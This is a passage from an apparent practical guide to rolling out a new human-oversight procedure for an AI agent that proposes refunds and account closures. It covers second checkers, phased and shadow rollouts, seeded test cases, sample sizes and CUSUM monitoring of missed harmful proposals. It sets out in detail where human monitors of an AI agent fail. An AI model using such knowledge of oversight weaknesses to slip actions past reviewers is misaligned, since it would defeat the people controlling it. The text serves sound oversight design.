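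The mail-order firm could copy the principle without the numbers by not putting two newcomers on one shift and by letting an experienced colleague decide on permanent account closures until a newcomer has had enough practice. Hours alone would be a poor measure of that practice. At one minute per proposal, 100 hours cover 6,000 proposals, of which only about 120 are harmful, so a newcomer spends nearly all that time approving proposals. The FAA dealt with a similar problem by requiring at least four complete flights, two of them at the controls, because a long-haul pilot could otherwise build up hours with hardly any take-offs or landings. The firm could likewise require newcomers to review a minimum number of harmful cases, including some in practice sessions.

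### When the second checker relies on the first

A second check seems to be the safest kind of support. If one overseer misses 10% of harmful proposals and another independently misses 10% of those, 1% get through. With 20 harmful proposals a week, that is one every five weeks on average.

However, two people tend to miss the same things. In the earlier example, the overseer missed 5% of 16 plain harmful proposals and 30% of four disguised ones. If the second checker has the same weaknesses, together they miss 0.04 plain and 0.36 disguised proposals a week. The total of 0.4 is twice the result of the simple calculation.

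The second checker also has a duller job. Of the 1,000 proposals the first overseer sees, 20 are harmful. She blocks 18 of those, along with 49 harmless ones, and approves the other 933, of which two are harmful. The second checker therefore sees one harmful proposal in about 470, and a colleague has already approved each one. She is unlikely to keep reading every record carefully for long.

Suppose she examines only one in three approvals and accepts the rest. Suppose also that the first overseer relaxes because someone else will also check, and misses 50% more of each type.

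| Arrangement | Harmful proposals that get through each week |
|---|---|
| One overseer | 2.0 |
| Two overseers, both careful | 0.4 |
| The second examines one approval in three | 1.5 |
| The first also relaxes | 2.2 |

In the last row of the table, two checkers let through more errors than one checker working alone. Nobody seems to have measured how much second checkers of AI systems rely on the first, so a firm should not use the table to estimate the size of this effect. But the effect is worth taking seriously, because first officers in the crew study often failed to challenge a captain's bad decision.

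A careful second checker may also block harmless approvals. If she blocks 5% of them, she adds about 47 needless blocks a week while preventing 1.6 misses. Her check is then worthwhile only if one miss does at least as much harm as about 29 needless blocks, before counting her 15 or 16 hours of work. A second check is easier to justify for account closures than for €30 refunds.

The firm could make the second checker less reliant on the first decision by hiding it until she has made her own. She should also get some proposals that the first overseer rejected, unmarked, so that she sees harmful cases more often. If the firm limits second checks to closures and high-value refunds, it will have time to do both checks properly. The first overseer should not know in advance which of her decisions will get a second check.

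### Supervisors who are new to the procedure themselves

On the day the new procedure starts, the supervisor may know it no better than her team does, and she has old habits too. If an overseer asks whether to approve an €80 refund with a matching order number, the supervisor may say yes at once, because that was the right answer when checks began at €200. She can pass this mistake on to everyone who asks her, so it can affect more cases than the same mistake by a single overseer.

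Airlines have the same problem when they buy a type of aircraft that none of their pilots has flown. The 75-hour rule would keep the aircraft on the ground, so the FAA can grant an exception. Boeing told the FAA that manufacturers' pilots help airlines in this situation. The mail-order firm's equivalent would be someone from the software supplier, who would know the software well but perhaps little about refund fraud, so the supervisor would still have to answer questions about the customers.

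It is better for supervisors to work through the queue in shadow mode before their teams start. At about 17 hours a week, a supervisor would need four and a half weeks to reach 75 hours. If the firm can't spare her for that long, she should at least handle the designed set of harmful cases and see the answers before anyone asks her for advice.

A supervisor who is new to the procedure can still encourage people to speak up. The surgeons in the 16 hospitals were learning the technique along with their teams, and the successful ones told their teams that they needed their input. Edmondson told Cath Lab Digest that she saw little evidence of junior staff changing a surgeon's approach, so the invitation probably has to come from the person in charge. A supervisor can make the invitation credible by answering "I don't know" to a difficult question and sending it to whoever wrote the new rule.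 In the first weeks, the rule's author should also settle disagreements between supervisors and overseers, because a newly trained overseer may be right about the new rule when an experienced supervisor is wrong.

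## Ways to stage the rollout

Even well-trained overseers with good supervisors will make some mistakes with a new procedure that they would not have made with the old one. How a firm stages the rollout determines how many overseers are learning at once, which cases they learn on, and whether someone experienced is still there to catch their mistakes.

Suppose the mail-order firm has grown to four teams, each of which handles 1,000 proposals a week, 20 of them harmful. It can stage the change in at least seven ways, and it can combine them:

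| Design | What the firm does | Risk it lowers | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-day switch | All four teams start on the same Monday | Confusion between two procedures | Everyone is inexperienced at once, and a fault in the screen affects every case |
| Phased by team | Another team starts every two weeks | A fault that affects every case before anyone finds it | Weeks in which teams follow different rules |
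| Phased by kind of case | Small refunds move first, account closures last | Beginners' mistakes on the most serious cases | Each overseer switches between procedures all day |
| Shadow mode | Overseers try the new procedure on real cases while the old one decides | Harm from beginners' mistakes | Extra work, and less care because nothing depends on the answer |
| Parallel running | Both procedures decide each case | Misses, if either can block | Extra work and more needless blocks |
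| Reduced workload | Overseers get fewer proposals at first | Haste | Delay and a backlog |
| Intermediate procedure | Some of the new steps start before the rest | A sudden loss of speed | Two changes to learn instead of one |

### One day or several groups

Sometimes the only safe option is to switch everyone on the same day. When Sweden moved to driving on the right, lorries and cars had to change sides together. A firm is in a similar position if two oversight teams can act on the same customer's account under conflicting rules. If it can keep the teams' cases separate, it can switch the teams together or one at a time.

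There is little evidence to guide that choice. Westbrook and colleagues wrote in 2022 that some hospitals favored sequential rollouts and others favored single-day rollouts, but that the evidence was limited and practical constraints often determined the choice. In 2023, Miake-Lye and colleagues found that research on switching between electronic records was mainly descriptive and not designed to guide future changes. The Medicare study of deaths covered only single-day switches, so it cannot show which approach is safer.

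The case for phasing therefore rests mostly on reasoning. If the new screen hides a customer's second account, the first team will probably notice, and the firm can fix the screen before the other three teams start. But the firm has to wait long enough between teams. At the Australian children's hospital, the groups of wards switched one week apart, so the last group started about seven weeks after the first. The hospital had time to fix faults that appeared in the first few days, but every ward in the trial had switched before anyone could know how long the extra errors would last.

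If the firm moves one team at a time, each overseer uses only one procedure, but the first team handles serious cases under the new procedure from its first day. Moving small refunds first and account closures last avoids this, but every overseer then switches between procedures many times a day, and handling small refunds may not prepare overseers for closures. The firm could instead move one team at a time and send that team's closures to a team that has not switched yet. This adds to the waiting team's work, so it is practical only for a rare kind of case.

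### How a phased rollout can become an experiment

If the firm draws the order of the teams at random and counts errors in all of them throughout, its phased rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial. Westbrook and colleagues chose this design because the hospital had already decided to introduce the software everywhere, so they could not leave half the wards on paper. The design also let them compare each ward with itself, which helped because the wards treated different kinds of patient.

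The waiting teams show what would have happened without the change. Suppose thieves become better at disguising themselves in the weeks before Christmas, so that everyone's miss rate rises by two percentage points every two weeks. Suppose also that the new procedure has no effect at all. The firm would then record these miss rates:

| Team | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
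|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old, 10% | New, 12% | New, 14% | New, 16% | New, 18% |
| B | Old, 10% | Old, 12% | New, 14% | New, 16% | New, 18% |
| C | Old, 10% | Old, 12% | Old, 14% | New, 16% | New, 18% |
| D | Old, 10% | Old, 12% | Old, 14% | Old, 16% | New, 18% |

The entries for the new procedure average 16% and those for the old one 12%, because more of the new procedure's weeks fell close to Christmas. A manager who compares these averages will wrongly conclude that the new procedure caused a third more misses. Within the same two weeks, teams on the old and new procedures have the same miss rate, so comparing them correctly shows that the procedure made no difference. This comparison is possible only in weeks 3 to 8, because in the other weeks all four teams follow the same procedure.

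A time trend can still distort the result if it affects some teams more than others. For example, if team A handles toys and team D handles garden furniture, the Christmas rush may affect only team A. Drawing lots stops a manager from choosing team A to go first, but team A still has a one in four chance of going first. With so few teams, the firm also needs to compare each team with its own earlier record.

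The effect of a new procedure also changes as people learn. Suppose it adds ten percentage points to a team's miss rate in the first two weeks, five in the next two and nothing after that. Comparing teams on the old and new procedures within each period then gives differences of 10, 7.5 and 5 points, which average 7.5. A firm that reports only this average will underestimate the increase in a team's first two weeks and won't see that it later disappears. The firm should report the effect by the number of weeks since each team switched.

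Staff who move between teams can distort the comparison. If an overseer from team A covers for someone in team D, she may open the customer's history for an €80 refund because she now does so every day. Team D's misses then fall although it has not switched, which makes the new procedure look worse by comparison. To address a similar problem, Westbrook and colleagues switched two wards together because people could walk directly between them and they treated similar patients. The firm can likewise treat teams that share staff as one group.

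The trial also depends on managers keeping to the schedule. Westbrook and colleagues had planned to include a second hospital, but it could not take part after it changed its own rollout plan.

### Shadow mode and parallel running

Shadow mode works best when one overseer decides a case under the old procedure and another tries the new procedure on it. An overseer who has just approved a proposal will probably approve it again, whatever the new screen shows. If a decision takes 90 seconds with the new screen, shadowing 200 randomly chosen proposals a week takes five hours. Only about four of the 200 will be harmful, so the firm is more likely to notice slow steps and missing information than a rise in missed harmful proposals.

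Shadow mode also cannot show whether a block takes effect before the parcel leaves, since the old procedure makes the real decision. Air traffic controllers get around this by running the new system live while the old one stands by. *European Network Operations Plan 2024-2029* (Vincent and Russo, 2024), from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, describes several changeovers planned this way.

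When the control centre in Nicosia moved to a new building, it planned to direct traffic from there for three hours at a time on certain days, while the old centre shadowed it. After three weeks, the new centre would take over fully and the old one would monitor it for another week. Bordeaux planned to first try its new control system for two hours in the middle of the night, with the old system shadowing.

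The mail-order firm could copy this by delaying every account closure for an hour after a team that has just switched procedures approves it. During that hour, an overseer who still uses the old procedure could reverse the decision.

Parallel running goes further, because both procedures decide every case. The firm then needs a rule for disagreements, and the choice of rule matters more than the firm might expect. Suppose the old procedure misses 10% of harmful proposals and blocks 5% of harmless ones, while the new one, in its first week, misses 20% and blocks 8%. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, a team gets these results each week:

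| Rule | Misses | Needless blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure alone | 2 | 49 |
| New procedure alone | 4 | about 78 |
| Either procedure can block | 0.4 | about 123 |
| Both procedures must agree to block | 5.6 | about 4 |

If both overseers must agree to block an action, more harmful actions get through than under either procedure alone. Letting either one block is much safer, but annoys two and a half times as many customers as the old procedure. It would also reduce misses by less than the table suggests, because two overseers tend to miss the same disguised proposals and may rely on each other. Parallel running is therefore easiest to justify for short periods and for rare, serious actions such as account closures.

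### Fewer cases while people learn

Air traffic control centres routinely reduce controllers' workload during a changeover. Before a centre changes its system or airspace, it tells EUROCONTROL how far it will lower its capacity (the amount of traffic its controllers accept) and when it expects to restore it. FlightGlobal quotes EUROCONTROL on an earlier reorganisation of airspace, mainly over France and Switzerland. EUROCONTROL expected capacity to fall at first, for safety reasons, while controllers and pilots learned the new airspace, and eventually to rise by 10% to 15%.

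Vincent and Russo list the planned reductions for the winter of 2024–2025, and EUROCONTROL (2025) lists those for the following winter. These are four of them:

| Control centre and change | Planned reduction in capacity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, system upgrade, October 2024 | 25% on the first day, then 20% for three days and 15% for four | At least eight days |
| Skopje, new system, planned for March 2025 | 50% for three days, 20% for four and 10% for four | 11 days |
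| Paris, new system, November 2024 to March 2025 | 22–26%, later 15–20%, finally about 10% | 19 weeks, including almost four back on the old system |
| Marseille, more freedom for aircraft to choose their routes, November 2025 | 30% for nine hours, 20% for the rest of the day, then 10% for 13 days | Two weeks |

Paris planned to return to its old system on 11 December and restart the new one on 7 January. The plan includes no reason for this pause, which kept the new system out of use over Christmas. The plan set the January restart at the same reduced capacity as in November, so controllers would not have handled more traffic straight after four weeks back on the old system. That seems wise, because old habits can return after a break.

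These plans do not record how many errors controllers made or how many the cuts prevented. The size of a cut also seems to be partly a matter of judgement. For the same new version of their control software, Paris planned a cut of 30% for one day and 10% for two more, while Reims planned 20% for a week and would have given up almost three times as much capacity in total. The centres may have had good reasons to differ, but a firm cannot simply copy a percentage from either.

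A capacity limit reduces traffic only when there would otherwise be more aircraft than it allows, so traffic can fall by less than capacity does. Paris expected that cutting capacity by about a quarter would require only about 5% fewer flights. A firm could likewise limit how many proposals an overseer receives per hour. This would protect her during the Monday morning rush, when she is most likely to hurry, and change little on a quiet afternoon.

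Refunds differ from flights because the firm still has to deal with the ones it postpones. Suppose an overseer normally handles 1,000 proposals a week, working up to 20 hours, and the firm cuts her load by 25% for two weeks and then by 10% for another two. That postpones 700 proposals. Once she is back to one minute per decision, she can handle 1,200 a week, so she will clear the backlog in three and a half weeks. If customers can't wait that long, the firm could bring in temporary staff for the simplest refunds or make the change in a quiet season. EUROCONTROL's options include extra staff and moving a changeover away from a busy period.

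The cut may also need to last longer than a few days. Miake-Lye and colleagues describe four studies of the time medical staff spent on patients and records, and all four found lower productivity immediately after a change of record system. In one of them, a glaucoma practice took six months to return to normal.

Preparation also reduces capacity. The centre in Brest planned to operate with two fewer airspace sectors for almost a year before introducing its new system, because two controllers from each of its 12 teams were preparing training and attending expert meetings. A firm that takes its best overseers off review work to design the new procedure will also lose capacity before the procedure starts.

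The main danger of a reduced workload is that it can make the new procedure look safer than it is. An overseer who catches every stolen account at 750 proposals a week may miss some at 1,000. The firm should therefore restore her workload gradually and check for errors at each step.

### Introducing part of the change first

A firm can also divide the change itself into steps. Rosman, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, in *On User Behaviour Adaptation Under Interface Change*, a paper from 2014, tested this with people who steered a ball through 20 mazes on a screen. They used three sets of controls:

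- With the simple controls, each arrow key moved the ball 20 pixels.
- With the intermediate controls, people typed two letters and then an arrow, which moved the ball 80 pixels. For left, this was q, h and the left arrow.
- With the complex controls, people typed four letters to move the ball 120 pixels. For left, they were q, h, h and w.

The complex controls moved the ball furthest per key press (30 pixels, compared with about 27 and 20), but people first had to learn the letters. One group went directly from the simple to the complex controls. Its times rose sharply at first, and it didn't become consistently faster than it had been with the arrows until a second round of 20 mazes. Another group used the intermediate controls for 20 mazes in between. It had only a small setback at each change and ended up about as fast with the complex controls as the first group, or slightly faster.

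This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two preliminary groups had four people each, and the paper gives no numbers for the two groups in this comparison. It also measured time, not errors, and people might get through an intermediate stage quickly and still make many mistakes. A wrong key in the maze delayed people by a second or two, whereas a wrong click in the mail-order firm can close somebody's account.

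The fruit-packing experiment seems to support making a changed control look as different as possible, whereas Rosman and colleagues made each version resemble the last. Students in the experiment made far fewer errors with a control that looked completely different than with familiar keys that had swapped functions.

The two results are compatible because the changes affected old habits differently. The intermediate and complex controls used the same first two letters for each direction, so what people had learned at one stage remained correct at the next. In the fruit-packing experiment, the old key press became wrong. An intermediate procedure is therefore suitable when the final one adds steps. The firm could require overseers to open the customer's history in the first month and to write a reason as well from the second month. If "approve" and "reject" have to swap positions, an intermediate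 layout would only give overseers another set of positions to unlearn. Going straight to the final design would be better, and it should look unlike the old one, for example by having overseers drag each proposal into one of two boxes.

Rosman and colleagues also let some people choose between the simple and complex controls after practising with both. Most chose the complex ones after about four rounds, and about 80% did after ten. The complex controls became faster for them only after about nine rounds, so this group was not especially impatient, but Rosman and colleagues warn that impatient users may give up on a better interface too soon. The experiment suggests that a sizeable minority may go back to the old screen at first if it remains available during a rollout.

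### Hazards of using two procedures at once

Phased rollouts, shadow mode and parallel running all keep the old and new procedures in use at the same time. This hybrid period creates hazards even when both procedures are excellent.

Overseers who alternate between procedures may carry habits from one into the other. In the experiment with alternating layouts, participants responded more slowly but with no measurable increase in errors, though they were tapping symbols rather than making decisions. The danger is probably greatest where the same inaction has opposite results. For example, unanswered proposals might lapse under the old procedure but go through under the new one. An overseer used to safely leaving a doubtful address change for later could then let it go through by doing the same under the new procedure.

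Authority can also become unclear when a case moves between teams that use different procedures. Suppose an €80 refund arrives at team D, which still uses the old procedure and is allowed to approve it at a glance. The customer then complains, and the complaint goes to team A, which must check the history under the new rule. If nobody has decided which rule applies, each team may assume that the other has checked it.

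Cases can also get lost between systems. When a hospital replaces its electronic record, staff have to transfer patients' data, and one publication in Miake-Lye and colleagues' review found that no two sites had done this the same way. The mail-order firm has to decide what happens to proposals waiting on the day a team switches. If the firm moves a waiting proposal from a queue where unanswered proposals lapse to one where they go through, the agent may carry out an action nobody has approved.

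It is safer to finish each case under the procedure in which it started and to label it accordingly. Every evening, the firm can also check that

proposals received = decided under the old procedure + decided under the new one + waiting in either queue.

If the agent has made 1,000 proposals, and the firm can account for 610 decided under the old procedure, 340 decided under the new one and 45 still waiting, five are missing.

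The Australian hospital took several steps to keep its two systems apart. When a ward switched, staff copied its paper charts into the software on the first day, and the hospital removed the charts and prescription pads. The pharmacy could not dispense a drug for that ward without an order in the software. These measures kept doctors from going back to paper, but duplicate orders still increased, partly because the two systems were still mixed to some extent.

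Nuclear power plants can spend much longer in this state. In *Human Factors Considerations in Control Room Modernization*, O'Hara and Stubler describe how upgrades to existing plants create "hybrid" controls, which mix analogue and digital instruments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance for reviewing such upgrades. Its *Human Systems Interface and Plant Modernization Process* (2000) identifies the design and installation of hybrid controls as potentially significant to safety, and lists the effects of temporary and changing control arrangements on staff among the important factors.

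The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) covers 12 areas, including staffing, training and monitoring staff performance after a change. One is how a plant puts a new design into service, including the pros and cons of different ways to carry out a modernisation programme. An applicant therefore has to consider the transition as well as the finished control room.

The NRC's 2000 guidance draws on research, site visits and interviews, but it acknowledges that there was too little research on some questions about upgrades to support any guidance. The document is a good reason to take temporary arrangements seriously, though it does not show how many errors they cause. For the mail-order firm, that would mean treating each stage as a procedure in its own right. Before team A switches, the firm should write down who decides which cases while only team A has switched, train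 all four teams in that arrangement, and test it with a few cases that move between teams. It should do the same before team B switches.

### Changing the AI on a different day

Introducing the new agent and the new procedure together shortens the disruption, because overseers have to adapt only once. But if misses then rise, the firm will not know which change caused the increase. It may retrain people who need a better screen, or redesign a screen that works. If it has to go back, it must reverse both changes, even though one may have been an improvement.

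Each change can also make the other harder to handle. An overseer who is looking for the right button has less attention left for an unfamiliar kind of mistake. If only one thing changes, she can rely on what she knows about the other.

It is usually better to change the oversight procedure before updating the agent. Overseers then learn the new procedure with an agent whose weaknesses they know, and the new safeguards are in place when the updated agent arrives. Updating the agent first makes sense if the current one is making dangerous mistakes that the update would prevent and the old procedure can control the updated agent.

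The air traffic control centre in Reims planned three changes between November 2024 and March 2025. It would hand over some lower airspace on 28 November, move a boundary with a neighbouring centre on 23 January and introduce a new software version in March. For each change, it planned to cut capacity by 20% for about a week, mostly in the sectors affected. With around eight weeks between changes, the controllers would have had some time to get used to each change before the next.

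Firms preparing for the EU's AI Act can often separate the changes too. Even where a redesign of the AI triggers the new duties, a firm can introduce better oversight before the redesign. The separation will not be complete, because some of the controls overseers need may come with the redesigned system.

### When waiting is more dangerous

Phasing has a drawback if the old procedure is worse than the new one, because some teams keep using it for longer. Suppose each of four teams misses two harmful actions a week under the old procedure and would miss one a week after learning the new one. If the teams start two weeks apart, the last three wait two, four and six weeks, which adds up to 12 team-weeks and 12 extra misses.

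Suppose also that each team makes ten extra misses while it learns. A single-day switch then causes 40 extra misses across the four teams. With phasing, the first team makes ten, but the firm fixes the faults it finds, so the other three make five each. That is 25, and the 12 from waiting bring the total to 37. Phasing is slightly better, but a small change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

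Now suppose thieves have found a trick that the old screen cannot reveal, so that each team misses six harmful actions a week. Waiting then costs five misses per team-week, or 60 in total, and phasing costs 85 compared with 40 for the single-day switch. In general, a single-day switch is better if

(old weekly misses − new weekly misses) × team-weeks of waiting > misses that phasing would prevent.

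A firm can seldom know these numbers exactly, but it can often tell which side is much larger. A single-day switch is justified if the old procedure is failing badly now and the firm has good reason to think the new one will fix the problem. A legal deadline the firm has known about for two years is not such an emergency, although it can become one if nobody prepares for it.

Even in a real emergency, the firm may be able to avoid both a dangerous old procedure and an unfamiliar new one by stopping the agent from doing whatever the old procedure cannot control. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it paused access to its long-running model. The mail-order firm could block all address changes for a week, except urgent ones, which clerks would handle by telephone. Customers would complain about the delay, but the firm could then train one team at a time and let the agent propose address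 changes only to teams that are ready.

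## Measuring errors and deciding when to proceed

A phased rollout protects customers only if the firm can tell, before the next group starts, whether the first group is missing more harmful actions. This is difficult because harmful actions are rare and the firm often never learns that an overseer missed one. The firm needs to have a way to measure misses and to decide before go-live how it will respond to the results.

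### Why real cases are too few

Suppose overseers miss 10% of harmful proposals under the old procedure, and the firm wants to notice if the new one raises this to 20%. The usual formula for the number of harmful cases it needs in each period is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 196 harmful cases before the change and 196 after it.

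If 2% of actions are harmful, the firm needs about 9,800 actions in each period. One overseer takes almost ten weeks to review that many, and by then her transition period may be over. Detecting a smaller rise takes many more harmful cases, about 680 in each period for a rise from 10% to 15% and about 3,800 for a rise from 10% to 12%.

A large firm gets through 9,800 actions quickly, but it still has to find out which were harmful, and the log records only what the overseers decided. A second person would have to re-examine all 9,800, which at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours per period. That person would probably miss some of the same disguised cases.

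With seeded cases, the firm knows the right answers in advance and needs only a few hundred harmful ones. But the results are useful only if overseers treat seeded cases as they would real ones, and how often harmful cases appear can affect whether they do.

### People miss more of what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) that people searching for something become much less accurate when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes their experiment as an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

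The effect seems to occur among experts at work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in its normal work.

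The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should have been more motivated when they believed they were reading real patients' images, which would have led to fewer misses in the clinic, not more.

Some kinds of harmful case are rare even among harmful cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the mail-order firm, 2% of proposals are harmful, but perhaps only 0.1% of proposals involve a stolen account.

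People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably decline. The increase in evidence needed may be smaller than the average estimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases, a possible sign of publication bias.

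The firm's training test, in which one case in five is harmful, cannot serve as the baseline for live work, in which one in fifty is. The new procedure would seem to have caused a rise in errors even if it had no effect. The firm should seed the same share of harmful cases before and after the change.

### Seeded cases can change the error rate

If rarity causes misses, adding harmful test cases might reduce them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 people who sorted images of blood cells on a commercial platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Another third of all the images were test images with known answers, and people got feedback and prizes based on their answers to these. When 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, people missed fewer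 cancerous cells among the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with students who searched for letters. Scattering 50 test displays with feedback among 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. However, false alarms were so rare to begin with that a small increase would have been hard to see.

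In their second experiment, students looked for two different letters, and in one version the test displays contained only one of them. Detection improved for that letter but not for the other. So if all the firm's seeded cases show the same kind of fraud, the measured miss rate may fall further than the real one.

Chen and Howe found less benefit from a large number of test cases. They compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people searched each image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for test images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with simulated tumours, the test images increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with a tumour from those without. In the other experiment, which used letters, people also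 took 22.8 seconds to decide that there was no target when test images were added, compared with 13.5 seconds when two people searched.

Seeding enough cases to make overseers more alert would also take a lot of their time. To raise the harmful share from 2% to 20%, the firm would have to add 225 harmful cases to the 1,000 proposals an overseer reviews each week, which would take her almost four more hours. Measuring her errors takes only five harmful and five harmless seeded cases a week. These add ten minutes of work and raise the harmful share to about 2.5%, which should barely affect how she works.

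Feedback can also distort the measurement. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every case, probably because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. The firm should therefore hold back the results of seeded cases until the end of each stage, then use them for training.

### Realistic cases that cannot do damage

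Many airports already use seeded cases. A threat-image-projection system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

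At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the threats inserted as tests. That may overstate how many real threats they would find, because screeners can recognise some of the test images. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged 34% to be flawed or implausible, after a correction for how the researchers drew the sample. In some, a threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others a gun lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners judged 65% of the images to be flawed or implausible when the threat was inserted among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inserted into a bag.

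A seeded refund can be just as obvious if the customer has no earlier orders or the account is a day old. The firm could base its cases on real past fraud, with names and numbers changed. It should include fraud that overseers originally missed, because cases that somebody caught are probably easier to spot. Evans and colleagues similarly included cancers that radiologists had overlooked a year or two earlier. None of the radiologists in their study reported recognising an inserted case.

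The firm should also keep the mix of plain and disguised fraud the same before and after the change, since a different mix alone would change the miss rate.

Seeded actions must never take real effect. Evans and colleagues used fictitious names and numbers and kept the cases out of official results. If an overseer approves a seeded refund, the software must record her decision and then stop the payment. It must also keep the case out of the agent's training data and prevent a seeded fraud report from reaching the police. The firm should test these safeguards before the first seeded case goes out. It should also tell overseers that test cases exist, without saying which ones they are, just as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had consented to take part.

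The firm also has to collect the results. The US Government Accountability Office found that airports had not submitted complete threat-image results to the national database. The gaps limited how far the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, could use the results to improve training.

### Ten answers from one person

Ten judgements by one overseer contain less information than one judgement each by ten overseers, because someone who is careless once is likely to be careless again. To correct for this, the firm multiplies the number of cases by

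1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per overseer and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. With ten cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. The 196 harmful cases become about 284, so the firm needs 29 overseers in each period.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the number of cases needed depends heavily on it. With a correlation of 0.2, the firm would need about 550 cases from 55 overseers. The firm can estimate its own correlation from the baseline. If it tests the same overseers before and after the change, lasting differences between them partly cancel out, so it probably needs fewer than 284 cases.

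If 30 overseers all get the same ten cases, one unusually tricky case can add 20 misses. To reduce the effect on the before-and-after comparison, the firm can prepare two sets of cases. Half the overseers get set A before the change and set B afterwards, and the other half get them in the reverse order.

### No misses in 60 cases

Some misses are so serious that a firm may want to see none. Suppose overseers review 60 seeded account closures, all harmful, and catch every one. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because overseers with that rate would have a 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of catching all 60.

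The general version is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains for drug side effects. If an event does not happen in any of *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that overseers miss fewer than 1% of harmful closures, the firm would need 300 cases without a miss, or more if each overseer handles several cases.

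A rule that allows no misses also fails many good groups. A group of overseers with a true miss rate of 1% would miss at least one of 60 closures 45% of the time. Investigating every missed closure within a day makes more sense than stopping the rollout automatically. It also makes sense to have a second person check closures while overseers are learning.

### A chart for weekly monitoring

Misses vary by chance from week to week. If 30 overseers get five harmful seeded cases each and have a true miss rate of 10%, they will miss 15 of 150 on average, but anything from 7 to 23 would be unremarkable. Reacting to every bad week will therefore interrupt the rollout unnecessarily, but waiting for the end of a stage may let a serious problem continue for a month.

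A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small signs of trouble over several weeks. The firm starts at zero and calculates each week

new total = old total + misses − 22,

replacing any negative result with zero. The 22 lies about halfway between the 15 misses expected at a rate of 10% and the 30 expected at 20%. In a normal week the total stays at or near zero, and after repeated bad weeks it climbs.

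Suppose the firm sounds an alarm when the total passes 10. At a steady miss rate of 10%, false alarms will almost never happen. At 20%, the total rises by eight a week on average, so the alarm usually comes within two or three weeks. At 15%, it takes about two months on average, so the firm still needs a proper count at the end of each stage. A lower limit would catch problems sooner, but could stop the rollout because of a brief rise in the first week.

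### A rollout with 90 overseers

Suppose the firm now has 90 overseers, each with 1,000 proposals a week, and moves them to the new procedure in three waves of 30, in random order. Throughout, each overseer gets five harmful and five harmless seeded cases a week. Each wave gets 300 harmful cases in two weeks, slightly more than the 284 the firm needs.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance when they test human review of AI. But ICO's *Human review* gives no figures for any of these, so the firm has to choose them itself. It might set these gates for the first wave:

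| Stage | Needed to proceed | Who decides | What triggers a pause or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, weeks 1–2, all 90 overseers | Results recorded for 95% of seeded cases, and overseers recognise fewer than 5% as tests | Head of quality | Pause seeding if a seeded action takes real effect |
| Shadow mode, weeks 3–4 | At most 45 misses in 300 harmful seeded cases, and an average of 90 seconds or less per decision | Author of the new procedure and a supervisor from the wave | Pause if the screen hides information. The old procedure still decides, so there is nothing to return to |
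| Go-live at 750 proposals a week, weeks 5–8 | At most 45 misses in 300 over the last two weeks, and needless blocks at most 8% | Safety lead, who is not responsible for the launch date | Pause if the chart passes 10. Return if overseers miss 45 of 150 in one week |
| Full load, weeks 9–12 | At most 36 misses in 300 over the last two weeks, and needless blocks at most 6% | Safety lead and head of operations, either of whom can refuse | Same as the previous stage |

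The second wave starts shadow mode after the first has passed the last gate. If nothing goes wrong, the whole rollout takes 32 weeks.

In shadow mode, each overseer tries the new procedure on about 200 real cases a week, so adding seeded cases makes harmful cases more common than in live work. Overseers will probably miss fewer harmful cases for that reason alone. A bad result at this gate is a good reason to stop, but a good result is only weak evidence of how overseers will perform after go-live.

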